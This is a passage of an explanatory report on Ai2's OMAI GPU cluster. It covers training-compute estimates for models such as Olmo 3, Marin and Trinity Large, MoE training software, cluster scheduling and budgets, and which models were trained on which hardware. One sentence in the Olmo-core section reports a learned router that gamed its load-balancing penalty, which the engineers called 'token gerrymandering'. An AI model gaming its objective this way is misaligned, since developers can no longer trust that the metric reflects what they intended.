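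The 6 is the number of operations that training takes per active weight for each token. To make a prediction, a GPU multiplies each active weight by an input and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. The GPU then compares the prediction with the real text and works backwards through the model. This takes four more operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition to calculate how the weight should change and another pair to pass the error back to the previous layer.

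The formula omits the computation for weight updates and attention. Weight updates add very little because they happen only once per step, and a step can cover tens of millions of tokens. Attention adds more because its computation per token grows with the length of the text. For the MoE models discussed here, it adds between a few percent and about a fifth to the formula's estimate.

Dividing by the speed of the cluster gives the time:

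days = training operations ÷ (GPUs × operations per second per GPU × utilization × 86,400)

There are 86,400 seconds in a day. Utilization is the share of the GPUs' rated speed that goes into the operations counted above. It is always well below 100 percent, because GPUs spend part of their time waiting for memory, the network or one another. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 57.4 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, retrained on Google's AI chips. Larger models, and MoE models in particular, usually have lower utilization.

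### Two examples on an assumed 1,024 GPUs

Since the size of the OMAI cluster isn't public, both examples assume 1,024 B300s. That is the top of the plausible range, so the real training times could be much longer. At their full speed of 2.25 petaflops each, 1,024 B300s would do about 2 × 10²³ operations a day.

For Olmo 3 32B, a dense model, the formula gives 6 × 32 billion parameters × 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations. The cluster would take 5.3 days to do them at full speed and 13 days at 40 percent utilization.

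The other example is a model like Marin 535B-A23B, a fully open MoE model that finished pretraining in November 2026. It has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, and its training used 18 trillion tokens. Training such a model requires about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the cluster 12.5 days at full speed and 31 days at 40 percent of that speed.

| Utilization | Olmo 3 32B | A model like Marin's |
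|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53 days | 125 days |
| 20% | 27 days | 62 days |
| 30% | 18 days | 42 days |
| 40% | 13 days | 31 days |
| 50% | 11 days | 25 days |

*Days of pretraining on an assumed 1,024 B300s.*

Marin's model has almost 17 times as many parameters as Olmo 3 32B but needs less arithmetic per token. Its training run is longer only because it uses more than three times as many tokens.

The number of GPUs matters more than any plausible change in utilization. With 88 GPUs, the bottom of the plausible range, the Olmo run would take about five months at 40 percent utilization, and the Marin run would take a year.

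Olmo 3's pretraining gives a first idea of what utilization to expect. It took about 40,700 GPU-days on H100s, which implies that the GPUs averaged about 30 percent of their rated speed, presumably including interruptions. If Ai2 achieved the same utilization on 1,024 B300s, the run would take about 18 days, compared with about 40 days on 1,024 H100s.

The formula also agrees well with a published total for Marin. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news article from the first weeks of the run, gives about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations for a planned 18.75 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.59 × 10²⁴, about 4 percent less, and attention should add roughly that much for a model of that shape.

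A developer can spend the same amount of computing on a large model and little text, or on a small model and a lot of text, so the amount alone does not determine how good the model will be. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes two earlier Marin models. One had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and trained on 1 trillion tokens. The other had 67 billion parameters, only 2 billion of them active, and trained on 10 trillion tokens. Each took roughly 10²³ operations, which 1,024 B300s at 40 percent utilization would complete in less than two days. The smaller model takes much less computing to run, which matters if scientists are supposed to use it on their own machines.

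### A check against Trinity Large

Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained its open-weight model Trinity Large on B300s, the same type of GPU that Ai2 has. The model has about 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that the company used 2,048 of the GPUs for 33 days, at a cost of about $20 million.

Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or 1.33 × 10²⁴ operations. In 33 days, 2,048 B300s at full speed could have done 1.31 × 10²⁵, which implies that utilization was about 10 percent. At 40 percent, the training would have taken just over eight days.

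Attention explains a small part of this. It is a relatively large share of Trinity Large's arithmetic because the model has few active parameters and was pretrained on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Counting attention would raise the utilization to at most about 12 percent.

The hardware was also very new. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the run as one of the first large ones on B300s. GPUs failed intermittently, and the problem eased only gradually as new firmware arrived. The team kept spare servers ready and set an alarm for when no training step finished within three minutes. A 33-day average includes all the time the GPUs spent stopped or restarting.

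Software also caused some of the low utilization. Early test versions of PyTorch 2.10, the standard software for training AI models, didn't fully support the B300, and later ones ran more slowly on it. The team had to search through the nightly releases for one that worked well. A later upgrade made training about 5 percent faster.

The design of the model probably mattered more than the PyTorch version. Trinity Large stores about 31 parameters for every one that a token uses, and the GPUs have to store, move and update all of them. Sirovatka and colleagues divided the model's weights among groups of 128 GPUs, or 16 servers, so much of this traffic must have gone over the slower network between servers. To increase speed, they made each expert larger than in their smaller models and had each token use four experts instead of eight. They don't say how much each of these problems slowed training.

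The $20 million can't have paid for GPU time alone. The run used about 1.6 million GPU-hours, so that would be more than $12 an hour. Ettinger and colleagues assumed $2 an hour for H100s when they priced Olmo 3. Even at three times that rate, Trinity Large would have cost less than $10 million to train. The rest presumably paid for things such as experiments, smaller models and preparing the data, which included more than 8 trillion tokens of machine-written text. Scaling the $20 million up or down would therefore be the wrong way to estimate the cost of a run on the OMAI cluster.

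An MoE model with low utilization can still be a good choice, because what matters to a developer is how many GPU-hours it takes to reach a given quality. If an MoE model needs half as much arithmetic as a dense model to reach that quality, it takes fewer GPU-hours even at 60 percent of the dense model's speed. At half the speed, it takes the same number.

### Mixture of experts and Olmo-core 3

Each MoE layer contains sub-networks called experts, and a small component called the router chooses a few of them for every token. If a layer has 128 experts and each token uses four, the GPUs do the arithmetic for only four per token, but they have to store all 128, exchange corrections for them and update them. Adding experts therefore increases the storage, communication and updating without increasing the useful arithmetic.

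The GPUs also have to exchange tokens in every MoE layer. When the router sends each token to four of 128 experts, the average expert handles only 1/32 of the tokens in a batch, which makes it harder to use each weight often enough to keep the tensor cores busy. The router doesn't distribute tokens evenly, so GPUs whose experts receive fewer tokens have to wait for the others.

Ai2's earlier software handled mixture-of-experts (MoE) models badly because it was designed for dense ones. It stored a slice of every layer on each GPU. Just before a layer was needed, every GPU collected the layer's complete weights from the others, used them and discarded them. Every token uses all of these weights in a dense model, but most of the weights in an MoE model process only a few tokens. *Supercharging Olmo-core* describes a test on eight B300s in which training slowed as the engineers added experts,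 although the work per token barely changed.

Olmo-core 3, which Ai2 released on 1 October 2026, is what Wiggers calls a redesigned mixture-of-experts (MoE) training system. It moves tokens between GPUs instead of moving the weights. Each GPU keeps its own experts in memory for the whole training step, and the software sends it only the tokens that need them. In most configurations this traffic stays among the eight GPUs of one server, where the links are fastest. For models too big for one server, the software also divides the layers among groups of servers. One copy of a 1.2-trillion-parameter model takes up 64 GPUs this way.

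*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* gives speeds for this software on eight-GPU B300 servers, the same type as OMAI's:

| Total parameters | Active parameters | GPUs | Petaflops per GPU | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9 billion | 1.6 billion | 16 | 0.90 | 40% |
| 40.9 billion | 4.3 billion | 128 | 0.84 | 37% |
| 137 billion | 7.4 billion | 128 | 0.84 | 37% |
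| 296 billion | 15.1 billion | 512 | 0.77 | 34% |
| 1.2 trillion | 58.4 billion | 512 | 0.86 | 38% |
| 2.38 trillion | 58.4 billion | 512 | 0.69 | 31% |

The two largest models used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, so their percentages overstate how well they used the hardware. They also saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. In a separate test on four GPUs, this reduced peak memory by a quarter and speed by a fifth. The largest run lasted only nine steps, which shows that a model of that size fits but not that Ai2 could train it for months.

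These figures are also somewhat optimistic because they are the best speeds the engineers observed, and the software assigned tokens to experts at random, which keeps the load even. With a router that learns, speed fell by about 1 percent for the smallest model and 9 percent for the next one. Developers normally add a penalty to the training objective to discourage uneven loads, but in one run the router learned to lower the penalty while the loads became more uneven, a behavior the engineers named "token gerrymandering".

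The measurements suggest that the B300 wasn't the main reason for Trinity Large's 10 percent. Ai2 reached 34 percent with a fairly similar model on the same GPUs, although it used a quarter as many and measured peak speed rather than a 33-day average.

Training the 1.2-trillion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If 1,024 B300s kept up the speed that Ai2 measured on 512, the run would last roughly 83 days, or about three months if learned routing reduced that speed by 9 percent. Ai2 could therefore train a model of that size on the OMAI cluster if the cluster has that many B300s and Ai2 dedicates them to the run. With 256 GPUs, training would take about a year.

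The eight-GPU servers put Ai2 at a disadvantage. NVIDIA also sells the Blackwell Ultra in racks where 72 GPUs share the fast links, so tokens can reach many more experts without crossing the slower network. NVIDIA reports 1,648 trillion operations per second per GPU for a 671-billion-parameter MoE model on these racks, almost twice the speed Ai2 reached with its 1.2-trillion-parameter model. The models and software also differed, so the links explain only part of the gap.

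### How the cluster compares with others

The table compares the assumed OMAI cluster with three other groups of GPUs. Speeds are in exaflops (thousands of petaflops) for dense 16-bit arithmetic. Those for the other three groups are based on an assumed speed of about 2.5 petaflops per GPU.

| System | GPUs | Date | Peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin's training run | 768 | August to November 2026 | 1.9 exaflops |
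| OMAI cluster (assumed size) | 1,024 | since May 2026 | 2.3 exaflops |
| Horizon supercomputer | 4,000 | planned for spring 2026 | 10 exaflops |
| Commercial cloud benchmark | 8,192 | June 2026 | 20 exaflops |

Marin is the closest comparison. It began at Stanford in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a nonprofit that wants to bring large-scale AI to universities. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced the run on 2 September and credited the computing to a gift from the foundation of NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori. Training had started about two weeks earlier, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). The GPUs were in data centers run by the cloud company CoreWeave.

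Open Athena expected pretraining to end on 1 December, but it ended on 5 November, after the full 18 trillion tokens. In September, Hall had described the run as "almost boringly well" behaved, with software that recovered from hardware failures automatically. His team had ten full-time members.

The run took roughly 80 days, which implies a utilization of about 19 percent. At that utilization, 1,024 B300s would need about 66 days to train the same model. Marin's developers knowingly gave up some speed. Dial writes that before the launch they asked every week whether to keep improving utilization or start. With 80 days available, a week's delay is worthwhile only if it makes the rest of the run about 10 percent faster. They started, and partway through the run they changed how the software exchanged tokens between experts.

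Huxiu reports that the team wrote its own software for distributing experts because the tools it used had no mature version for GPUs. When too many tokens went to one expert, the software dropped some of them, and the team aimed to keep the losses to around 3 percent.

Marin shows that 768 GPUs are enough to train a fully open model with more than 500 billion parameters in under three months. If the OMAI cluster has roughly 1,024 GPUs, Ai2 has enough hardware to train a model of Marin's size.

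Horizon is a separate project from OMAI, under a separate award, but the two are easy to confuse because NSF funds both and both are near Austin. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) at the University of Texas runs Horizon in a data center in Round Rock, just north of Austin. Installation was under way in November 2025, with full operation expected in spring 2026, according to TACC's *NSF LCCF Horizon Supercomputer To Power Breakthroughs for the Nation’s Leading Scientists*.

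TACC lists 20 exaflops of 16-bit AI performance. That is 5 petaflops for each of 4,000 GPUs, twice what a Blackwell GPU can do in ordinary training, so the figure is almost certainly for sparse calculations. The data center is designed for 15 to 20 megawatts, while 1,024 B300s would need about 2.2 megawatts, including cooling.

The two machines also do different jobs. Horizon is for 10,000 to 15,000 users a year, who get time through peer-reviewed applications, and it handles conventional simulations as well as AI. A team that wanted a quarter of it for three months would compete with thousands of other scientists, while Ai2 can start a long run on the OMAI cluster without outside approval.

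Commercial clusters are larger still. In June 2026, NVIDIA reported that its cloud partners had used up to 8,192 Blackwell GPUs at once in MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training speed. One entry finished the test for a 671-billion-parameter model in about two minutes. The test is much shorter than a full training run. At 16-bit speed, the GPUs could have processed at most about 10 billion tokens in that time. Commercial companies have at least this many GPUs and may have more, since a benchmark entry doesn't need to use a whole site.

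Still, a cluster of 8,192 GPUs is eight times the size assumed here for OMAI. At 40 percent utilization, it could finish the Marin-sized run in about four days, compared with a month on 1,024 B300s. A company with that much hardware could see a recipe fail and try again several times before Ai2 finished its first attempt.

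## How researchers share the GPUs

Ai2 would need all of the assumed 1,024 B300s to train a model the size of Marin's in a month, but about 150 of its researchers also want GPUs for their own work. In October 2026, Ai2 reported that at any moment these researchers have asked for two to three times as many GPUs as are available. Half to two-thirds of that demand is therefore always unmet.

In its October post, Ai2 explains how it rebuilt its scheduler, the software that decides which jobs run, when, and on which GPUs. The post covers all of Ai2's clusters, so neither the shortage nor the new scheduler is specific to OMAI. The jobs include training language and vision models, running simulations for robots, and post-training agents that do scientific work.

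### Four measures of a cluster

Ai2's infrastructure team uses four measures, which it arranges as a pyramid. From the bottom up, they are:

- availability, how often the hardware is healthy and ready for work
- occupancy, the fraction of that available time in which a GPU has a job
- impact, how often the most valuable jobs are the ones that get GPUs
- utilization, the fraction of a GPU's capacity that a job uses while it runs

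Suppose a cluster has 1,000 GPUs. With 95 percent availability, 950 of them work. With 90 percent occupancy, 855 of those have a job. If those jobs use 40 percent of the hardware's capacity, the cluster does as much arithmetic as 342 GPUs at full speed. Impact concerns what the arithmetic is used for, so it doesn't change that number.

Each measure depends on the ones below it. A scheduler can't assign a broken GPU, and choosing the best job doesn't help if the GPU stays empty. Utilization is at the top because speeding up a job does little good if the job wasn't worth running.

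The measures can also mislead managers who look at only one of them. A job that does nothing still counts toward occupancy, and utilization is just as easy to inflate. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) describes a search company that gave users dedicated machines only if they could guarantee high utilization. Some users responded by adding infinite loops to their code.

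### What went wrong with priorities

Ai2's researchers submit jobs through Beaker, an in-house system that finds a free machine, runs a program on it and saves the results. Ai2's *Source code for beaker.types* lists four priority levels (low, normal, high and urgent) and a setting for whether a job is preemptible, meaning that the scheduler may stop it to make room for another. Under the old rules, researchers could turn preemption off, but only on a limited number of GPUs per team. Beyond that limit, a team could run only preemptible jobs, and only on idle GPUs.

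Researchers could raise their jobs' priority without penalty, so they kept doing it. Eventually, only high-priority jobs got GPU time. Default settings may have contributed. According to Ai2's setup guide for OlmoEarth, its family of Earth-observation models, jobs launch at high priority unless researchers choose another level. The default is normal priority in Ai2's *Source code for olmo_core.launch.beaker*, which launches Olmo training jobs. If both defaults applied at the same time, an Olmo researcher who didn't change the setting would have waited behind the OlmoEarth team.

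Some researchers also kept idle jobs running to hold GPUs, which Ai2 calls squatting. When a training run went wrong, they needed a GPU right away to investigate, and new debugging jobs took too long to start, so they connected to the idle job instead. Holding an eight-GPU server this way for a week wastes 1,344 GPU-hours, or about $2,700 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ai2 used to price Olmo 3.

Protected jobs caused a third problem. When a server had a known fault, engineers couldn't just stop a protected job on it and start the repair. Ai2's on-call engineers spent most of their support-ticket time negotiating shutdowns with the owners of these jobs. The rule was meant to protect important work, the third level of the pyramid, but it reduced availability, the bottom level.

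Ai2 admits it was slow to find the causes. It first tightened control over who could set each priority, then worked around the scheduler by giving important projects their own GPUs.

### Why fixed sets of GPUs also failed

The team came to see its problem as a tragedy of the commons, in which people sharing a scarce resource each act in their own interest and collectively get a worse result. A standard remedy is ownership. A team with its own GPUs has no reason to reserve them with empty jobs, because it would only waste its own resources.

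But a research team's need for GPUs varies. A team may spend weeks preparing data or analyzing results, then want as many GPUs as it can get. Suppose two teams own 64 GPUs each, and each could use 128 for a different half of the year. With fixed sets, 64 GPUs are always idle. If the teams shared all 128, none would be idle, and each team would have twice as many GPUs when it needed them. Ai2 saw this on its own clusters, where GPUs sat idle while other teams waited.

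One solution is to let other people borrow idle GPUs. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how Runway, which trains video-generation models, does this. Its teams have reserved quotas, jobs from a shared queue run on whatever is idle, and the scheduler preempts those jobs when the owners want their GPUs back. Runway reports that utilization rose by more than 20 percentage points. Ai2 chose instead to give each team a share of GPU time and let the scheduler find the GPUs.

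### Budgets, fair shares and time slices

Under the new system, Ai2's leaders give each research effort a budget of GPU time before anyone submits jobs, based on the impact they expect from the effort. Managers then divide their portion among their projects and researchers. If a language-model group has half of the GPU time and its manager gives one project 40 percent of that, the project has 20 percent of the total.

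*Heterogeneity-Aware Cluster Scheduling Policies for Deep Learning Workloads* (2020) describes this kind of hierarchy, in which one rule divides resources among departments and another divides each department's share among its jobs. The paper notes that many schedulers for data analytics already supported such policies.

Budgets give teams a reason not to park jobs, because a parked job now uses up the team's own time. A researcher who marks every job as urgent should at most delay colleagues who share the same budget. Budgets may also reduce reported demand, since some of the requests for two to three times the available GPUs probably came from people who asked because asking didn't use up any budget.

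A budget needs to account for the type of GPU, since an hour on a B300 is worth about two on an H100. Ai2 could set a separate budget for each type or an exchange rate between them.

The second part of the system, fair-share allocation, uses the budgets to determine which job runs next. The basic method is max-min fairness. In an example from the slides for the 2011 paper by Ghodsi and colleagues, three users are each entitled to a third of a machine. If one wants only 20 percent, the other two get 40 percent each. In the weighted version, a user with twice the weight gets twice the share. Ai2's budgets can serve as the weights, and while a team has nothing to run, the others can use its share.

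A scheduler that considers only current use can still be unfair over time. In a January 2026 post, NVIDIA describes two teams with identical entitlements, one of which runs job after job while the other's job stays in the queue indefinitely. NVIDIA's scheduling software addresses this by recording how much each team has used and favoring those that have been waiting. University clusters work similarly. *Governance & Fairshare*, the Kempner Institute's rules for an AI cluster at Harvard, guarantees access averaged over several months, so a group may be well above or below its share on any given day. Ai2's budgets are amounts of time, so its scheduler presumably also records some past use.

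Fair shares don't help much if a running job can keep its GPUs indefinitely, so Ai2's third change is what it calls a time-slicing contract. In general, time-slicing means that a job gets its GPUs for a limited period, after which the scheduler can give them to someone else. The word "contract" suggests a mutual agreement in which researchers accept that their jobs may have to stop, and the scheduler doesn't interrupt a job before its slice ends.

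A known stopping time matters because a job that stops without warning loses all work since its last checkpoint. If a run on 1,024 GPUs stops half an hour after a checkpoint, it loses 512 GPU-hours of work. *GFS* (2025), which studies cloud companies that rent out spare GPUs, describes a similar loss. If a provider takes a GPU back before the guaranteed period ends, it can't charge for the time and the customer loses their progress.

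Large jobs are harder than small ones to fit into slices. A training run on many servers needs all of them at once, an arrangement called gang scheduling. Ai2's launcher for Olmo waits up to 90 minutes for all the servers in a job to be ready. If the scheduler preempts one server, the rest of the job stops too.

Suppose a cluster of 1,024 GPUs is running 64 jobs on 16 GPUs each, in 24-hour slices that end at evenly spaced times. One slice ends every 22.5 minutes, so a small debugging job that was next in line would wait at most that long. That would remove the main reason for squatting. But a job that needs 512 GPUs has to wait for 32 slices to end, which takes almost 12 hours. If the scheduler kept the first GPUs idle until the last were free, it would waste about 3,000 GPU-hours. It could instead run short jobs in the gaps, or it could arrange for many slices to end together, though small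 jobs might then wait longer.

Ai2 wants the whole system to favor high-impact research, shorten queue waits and keep the GPUs busy. It says the change has already moved debate about what each project deserves from daily operations to an open budgeting process.

### An example with three teams

The following example uses invented numbers. A cluster has 96 GPUs, and three teams share a 20-day budget of 1,920 GPU-days. The language team gets 50 percent of the budget, and the vision and robotics teams get 25 percent each. Every job uses 16 GPUs and runs in 24-hour slices that end at midnight. The language and vision teams always have more jobs waiting than they can run.

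For the first ten days, the robotics team is still building its simulator and submits no jobs. The scheduler divides the cluster between the language and vision teams two to one, in proportion to their budgets. The language team runs four jobs on a total of 64 GPUs, and the vision team runs two on a total of 32.

At 6 p.m. on day 10, the robotics team submits a large batch of jobs. The slices already running have six hours left, so the new jobs wait until midnight. By then, the language team has used 640 of its 960 GPU-days and the vision team 320 of its 480, while the robotics team still has all 480. To let every team finish on budget, the scheduler stops two language jobs and one vision job, which save checkpoints and return to the queue. Three robotics jobs then start on the 48 free GPUs.

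| | Language | Vision | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 960 GPU-days | 480 GPU-days | 480 GPU-days |
| GPUs on days 1–10 | 64 | 32 | 0 |
| GPUs on days 11–20 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Total used | 960 GPU-days | 480 GPU-days | 480 GPU-days |

If each team had a fixed set of GPUs, the robotics team's 24 would have sat idle for ten days, and the team would have finished with only 240 GPU-days. It would also have finished with 240 if the scheduler had shared out idle GPUs but kept no record of past use, because it would have received only its normal 24 GPUs from day 11. The other teams would have kept the extra GPU time they gained while it was away. Under Ai2's old rules, the robotics jobs might have had to wait for protected jobs to finish, however long that took.

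In the example, the scheduler makes up for a team's idle time in full, which can give that team too much of the cluster at once. If the robotics team had waited until day 16, it could have claimed all 96 GPUs for the last five days and stopped everyone else's work. A scheduler can prevent this by gradually giving less weight to older usage or by limiting how much time a team can save up. But an institute that occasionally needs most of a cluster for one big model may want to allow some saving.

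### Comparison with Dominant Resource Fairness

Max-min fairness works for a single resource, but jobs need processor cores and memory as well as GPUs. Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF), the method in the 2011 paper, extends it to several resources. The scheduler finds the resource that each user takes the largest fraction of, then keeps those fractions equal across users.

Suppose a cluster has 90 GPUs and 900 ordinary processor cores. A language-model team needs 5 cores for every GPU, while a robotics team that runs simulations needs 20. The language team's dominant resource is GPUs, and the robotics team's is cores. DRF gives the language team 60 GPUs and 300 cores, and the robotics team 30 GPUs and 600 cores, so each has two-thirds of its dominant resource. If they had split the cluster equally, the language team could have used only 45 GPUs and the robotics team only 22.

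Ghodsi and colleagues show that under Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF), no user would do better with an equal split, and users can't get more by lying about what their jobs need. But Ai2's researchers were exaggerating how important their jobs were, not how many cores they needed, and DRF has no way to check importance. Ai2's leaders therefore set the value of each effort in advance. The two methods could also be combined by using budgets as the weights in DRF, which might be useful for Ai2's robot simulations if they turn out to be limited by ordinary processors.

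### Judging research before the results

Ai2 argues that leaders can decide in advance which projects matter most, but that nobody can predict how much GPU time a project will need, because that depends on experiments that haven't happened yet.

That distinction is useful, but the value of a research project depends on the same experiments. A leader who funds a new training method is guessing that it will work.

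Leaders also depend on what researchers tell them. Ai2 notes that users often know the value of their jobs better than the organization does and may have reasons to hide it. Users could exaggerate under the old system by marking a job as high priority, and a manager can still exaggerate in a budget meeting under the new one. The new system is probably still an improvement, since leaders can compare the claims side by side and later check them against results. Teams also still decide which of their own jobs to run first, which they can judge better than leaders can.

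Mistakes could especially hurt new ideas. A project with a small budget can use other teams' idle GPU time, but that time may be scarce when researchers want two to three times as many GPUs as are available.

Larger companies have similar disputes. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing allocation in favor of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. The cut may not have been why he left, and Google may have chosen the better project. But an institute can lose researchers over these decisions even when it decides well.

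It will also be hard to tell whether Ai2's leaders choose well. Software can measure availability, occupancy and utilization directly, but to measure impact, someone must first decide which jobs were the most valuable. If Ai2 uses its own budgets to decide, a high impact score will show only that the scheduler followed those budgets. A better test would be to compare the GPU time each project received with the useful models or findings it had produced after a year or two.

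The largest runs are the riskiest. If Ai2 has 3,000 GPUs in all, a run on 1,024 of them for three months would take up about a third of the total, and Ai2's leaders would have to commit to it before they knew how good the model would be.

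## Which models came from the project, and on which machines

By early December 2026, Ai2 had not released a model from a run on that scale. Ai2 also didn't claim that the new cluster had trained any of the models listed in its launch announcement. The announcement can give a different impression because the list of finished work follows the news about the machines. Ai2 introduced the list with the words "Research supported through NSF OMAI is already producing results", which refer to the project, then almost nine months old.

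### What Ai2 credits to OMAI

The launch post credits the project with Molmo 2, MolmoPoint, Olmo Hybrid and a method for training search agents. By April 2026, Ai2's project page listed the same three models and five other releases.

| Release | What it is | Date | Training hardware | Paper acknowledges the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | language models | November 2025 | up to 1,024 H100s | – |
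| DR Tulu | research agent | November 2025 | – | – |
| Molmo 2 | vision-language models | December 2025 | – | – |
| Bolmo | language models that read bytes | December 2025 | H100s for Olmo 3, its starting point | – |
| SERA | coding agent | January 2026 | – | – |
| Olmo Hybrid | language model | March 2026 | 512 H100s, then 512 B200s | yes |
| MolmoPoint | vision-language model that points | March 2026 | – | – |
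| BAR | method for adding skills to a model | April 2026 | – | yes |
| Search-agent method | training method | by May 2026 | – | – |

*A dash marks a detail that Ai2 doesn't give in either list. The paper on the release may give it.*

The project page dates BAR to July 2025, a month before NSF and NVIDIA announced the OMAI award. That date is almost certainly wrong. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, a paper from April 2026. They used data made for Olmo 3, which came out in November 2025, to train one part of their model to code. They also acknowledge an Office of Naval Research award whose number belongs to fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025.

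All the models in the table came out before Ai2 announced the cluster on 7 May. Those dates alone don't rule out the use of its B300s, since a cluster can be in use before its owner announces it. But the documented hardware for Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid is older than the B300s.

### What an acknowledgement shows

The papers on Olmo Hybrid and BAR both acknowledge support from NSF award 2413244, the federal part of OMAI. The award therefore paid for some of the research, which might have been a student's time, a dataset or some computing, but the acknowledgements don't show which. Noah Smith, who leads OMAI, is a coauthor of both papers, so the connection could be through people rather than machines. Morrison and colleagues also thank an NSF fellowship program and the Office of Naval Research, but don't say which parts of the work each source funded.

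OMAI probably supported only the last part of Olmo 3's development. The award began on 15 August 2025, and Olmo 3 came out in November. The 56 days needed to train the 32-billion-parameter version would fit between those dates, but Ai2 must have started collecting the data and testing the recipe well before August.

Ettinger and colleagues trained both versions of Olmo 3 on H100s, certainly not on the new machines. The 7-billion-parameter version used 512 GPUs for pretraining, 128 for midtraining and 256 for training on long documents. The larger version used 512 for midtraining and 1,024 for long documents. The servers exchanged data through TCPXO, a Google networking technology, at 200 gigabits per second for each GPU. This suggests that the training ran on Augusta, the cluster Ai2 used at Google Cloud, rather than on anything near Austin.

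Ai2 made Bolmo by adapting Olmo 3 in a short extra training run, so most of the computing behind Bolmo was done on H100s, wherever the extra run took place. BAR is harder to assign to one machine. It starts from an existing 7-billion-parameter model based on Olmo 2 and adds parts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Researchers can train these parts separately, on different hardware and at different times, and then merge them.

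### How Ai2 trained Olmo Hybrid

Olmo Hybrid has the best-documented hardware of any model in the table. Ai2 started pretraining it on 512 H100 GPUs and moved it about halfway through to 512 B200s hosted by Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs.

Lambda's *Open model, open metrics* reports that pretraining on its machines ran from 25 to 31 December 2025 and covered 3 trillion tokens in 6.19 days. The team worked on midtraining and long documents from 1 to 5 January, and the model came out on 5 March. Lambda's summary, which mentions 512 GPUs and 3 trillion tokens, covers only the second half of pretraining, since the model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens in total.

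Training was active for 97 percent of the run's elapsed time, and the median recovery from a failure took less than four minutes. The mean was almost 39 minutes because of one long outage. Before each start, software checked that the GPUs were cool and idle. If a server failed the check, the software excluded it and restarted the job on spare hardware instead of continuing with fewer GPUs.

From these figures, the usual formula gives about 1.3 × 10²³ operations for the second half of pretraining, so the B200s averaged roughly 20 percent of their rated 16-bit speed. B300s are no faster at this precision, so the same job on 512 of them would presumably also have taken about a week.

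*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) thanks Lambda for the use of its machines, and three Lambda employees are coauthors. The paper also thanks the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, a US Department of Energy supercomputing center, but doesn't specify what the team used it for. The team tested how fast the finished model generates text on a server with eight A100s, the generation of NVIDIA GPUs before the H100. Research for this model therefore used at least three types of GPU, none of them a B300, but it still counts as OMAI research because the project supported it.

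### Whether the B300s were in use before May

The move to Lambda is indirect evidence that the OMAI cluster wasn't ready in December 2025. If Ai2 had had several hundred working B300s of its own, it would have had little reason to move a long run to another company's B200s. The move required building a new system for launching jobs and checking that the training code worked there.

The period between January and May is less clear. Engineers normally test a new cluster before putting it into service, so some B300s were probably running jobs in the weeks before the announcement, but neither of Ai2's lists connects a credited model with those tests. Ai2 (2026) wrote in its June newsletter that it had brought the infrastructure online "this month", apparently meaning May, and that OMAI "will produce" open source work for others to build on. The future tense suggests that Ai2 didn't think the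 cluster had a record of finished models yet.

Some news summaries also link MolmoAct and MolmoAct 2 to the cluster. MolmoAct came out in August 2025, about nine months before the launch. MolmoAct 2 came out on 5 May 2026, two days before the launch, which probably explains the confusion. The newsletter may have added to it by putting the cluster directly below MolmoAct 2. But Ai2 presented them as separate news, and the launch post doesn't include either robot model among the project's results. The paper on MolmoAct 2 describes Jupiter, Ai2's older H100 cluster, so Ai2 probably did at least some of the training there.

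### Releases since May

Ai2 has released several more models since the launch, and some of them may have used the new machines. So far, the training hardware is unconfirmed for all of these:

- EMO, a language model made of parts that specialize in different topics. It appeared in the same June newsletter as the cluster, which leaves little time for a long run on the B300s after the launch.
- MolmoMotion, another member of the Molmo family.
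- Olmicro, the suite of small models released on 30 November.
- DR Tulu 2, a research agent with 4 billion parameters, released on 1 December.
- Molmo 3, a vision-language family with versions of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, released on 3 December.

Olmicro, DR Tulu 2 and Molmo 3 were part of a week of releases that Ai2 called Beyond the Model. When Ai2 introduced the week on 30 November, it mentioned neither OMAI nor any hardware, but all three continue work that Ai2 has credited to the project. Olmicro uses a hybrid design, as Olmo Hybrid does, and DR Tulu 2 succeeds DR Tulu. Ai2's *Molmo 3* describes a model that builds on MolmoPoint's pointing method and reuses training data from Molmo 2. Ai2 could reasonably add all three to its OMAI list, but that would not show where it trained them.

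By then, the cluster had been running for more than six months, and Ai2's researchers share their GPUs, so at least one of the three very likely used B300s for some experiments. But models of this size don't need a new cluster, and GPUs aren't always the main constraint. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* explains that commercial web search had become the bottleneck in training such agents. Search fees alone were about $5,000 per training run of the original DR Tulu. For the new version, its developers built simulated search environments that run on local machines.

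Ai2 also released no new flagship language model in the months before. It posted nine items to its news page from August to November. Two were about new models, OlmoEarth v1.3 for satellite images and AstaBrief, which writes scientific reports with citations. The others covered software, partnerships, events and a paper in *Nature*.

### What has run on B300s

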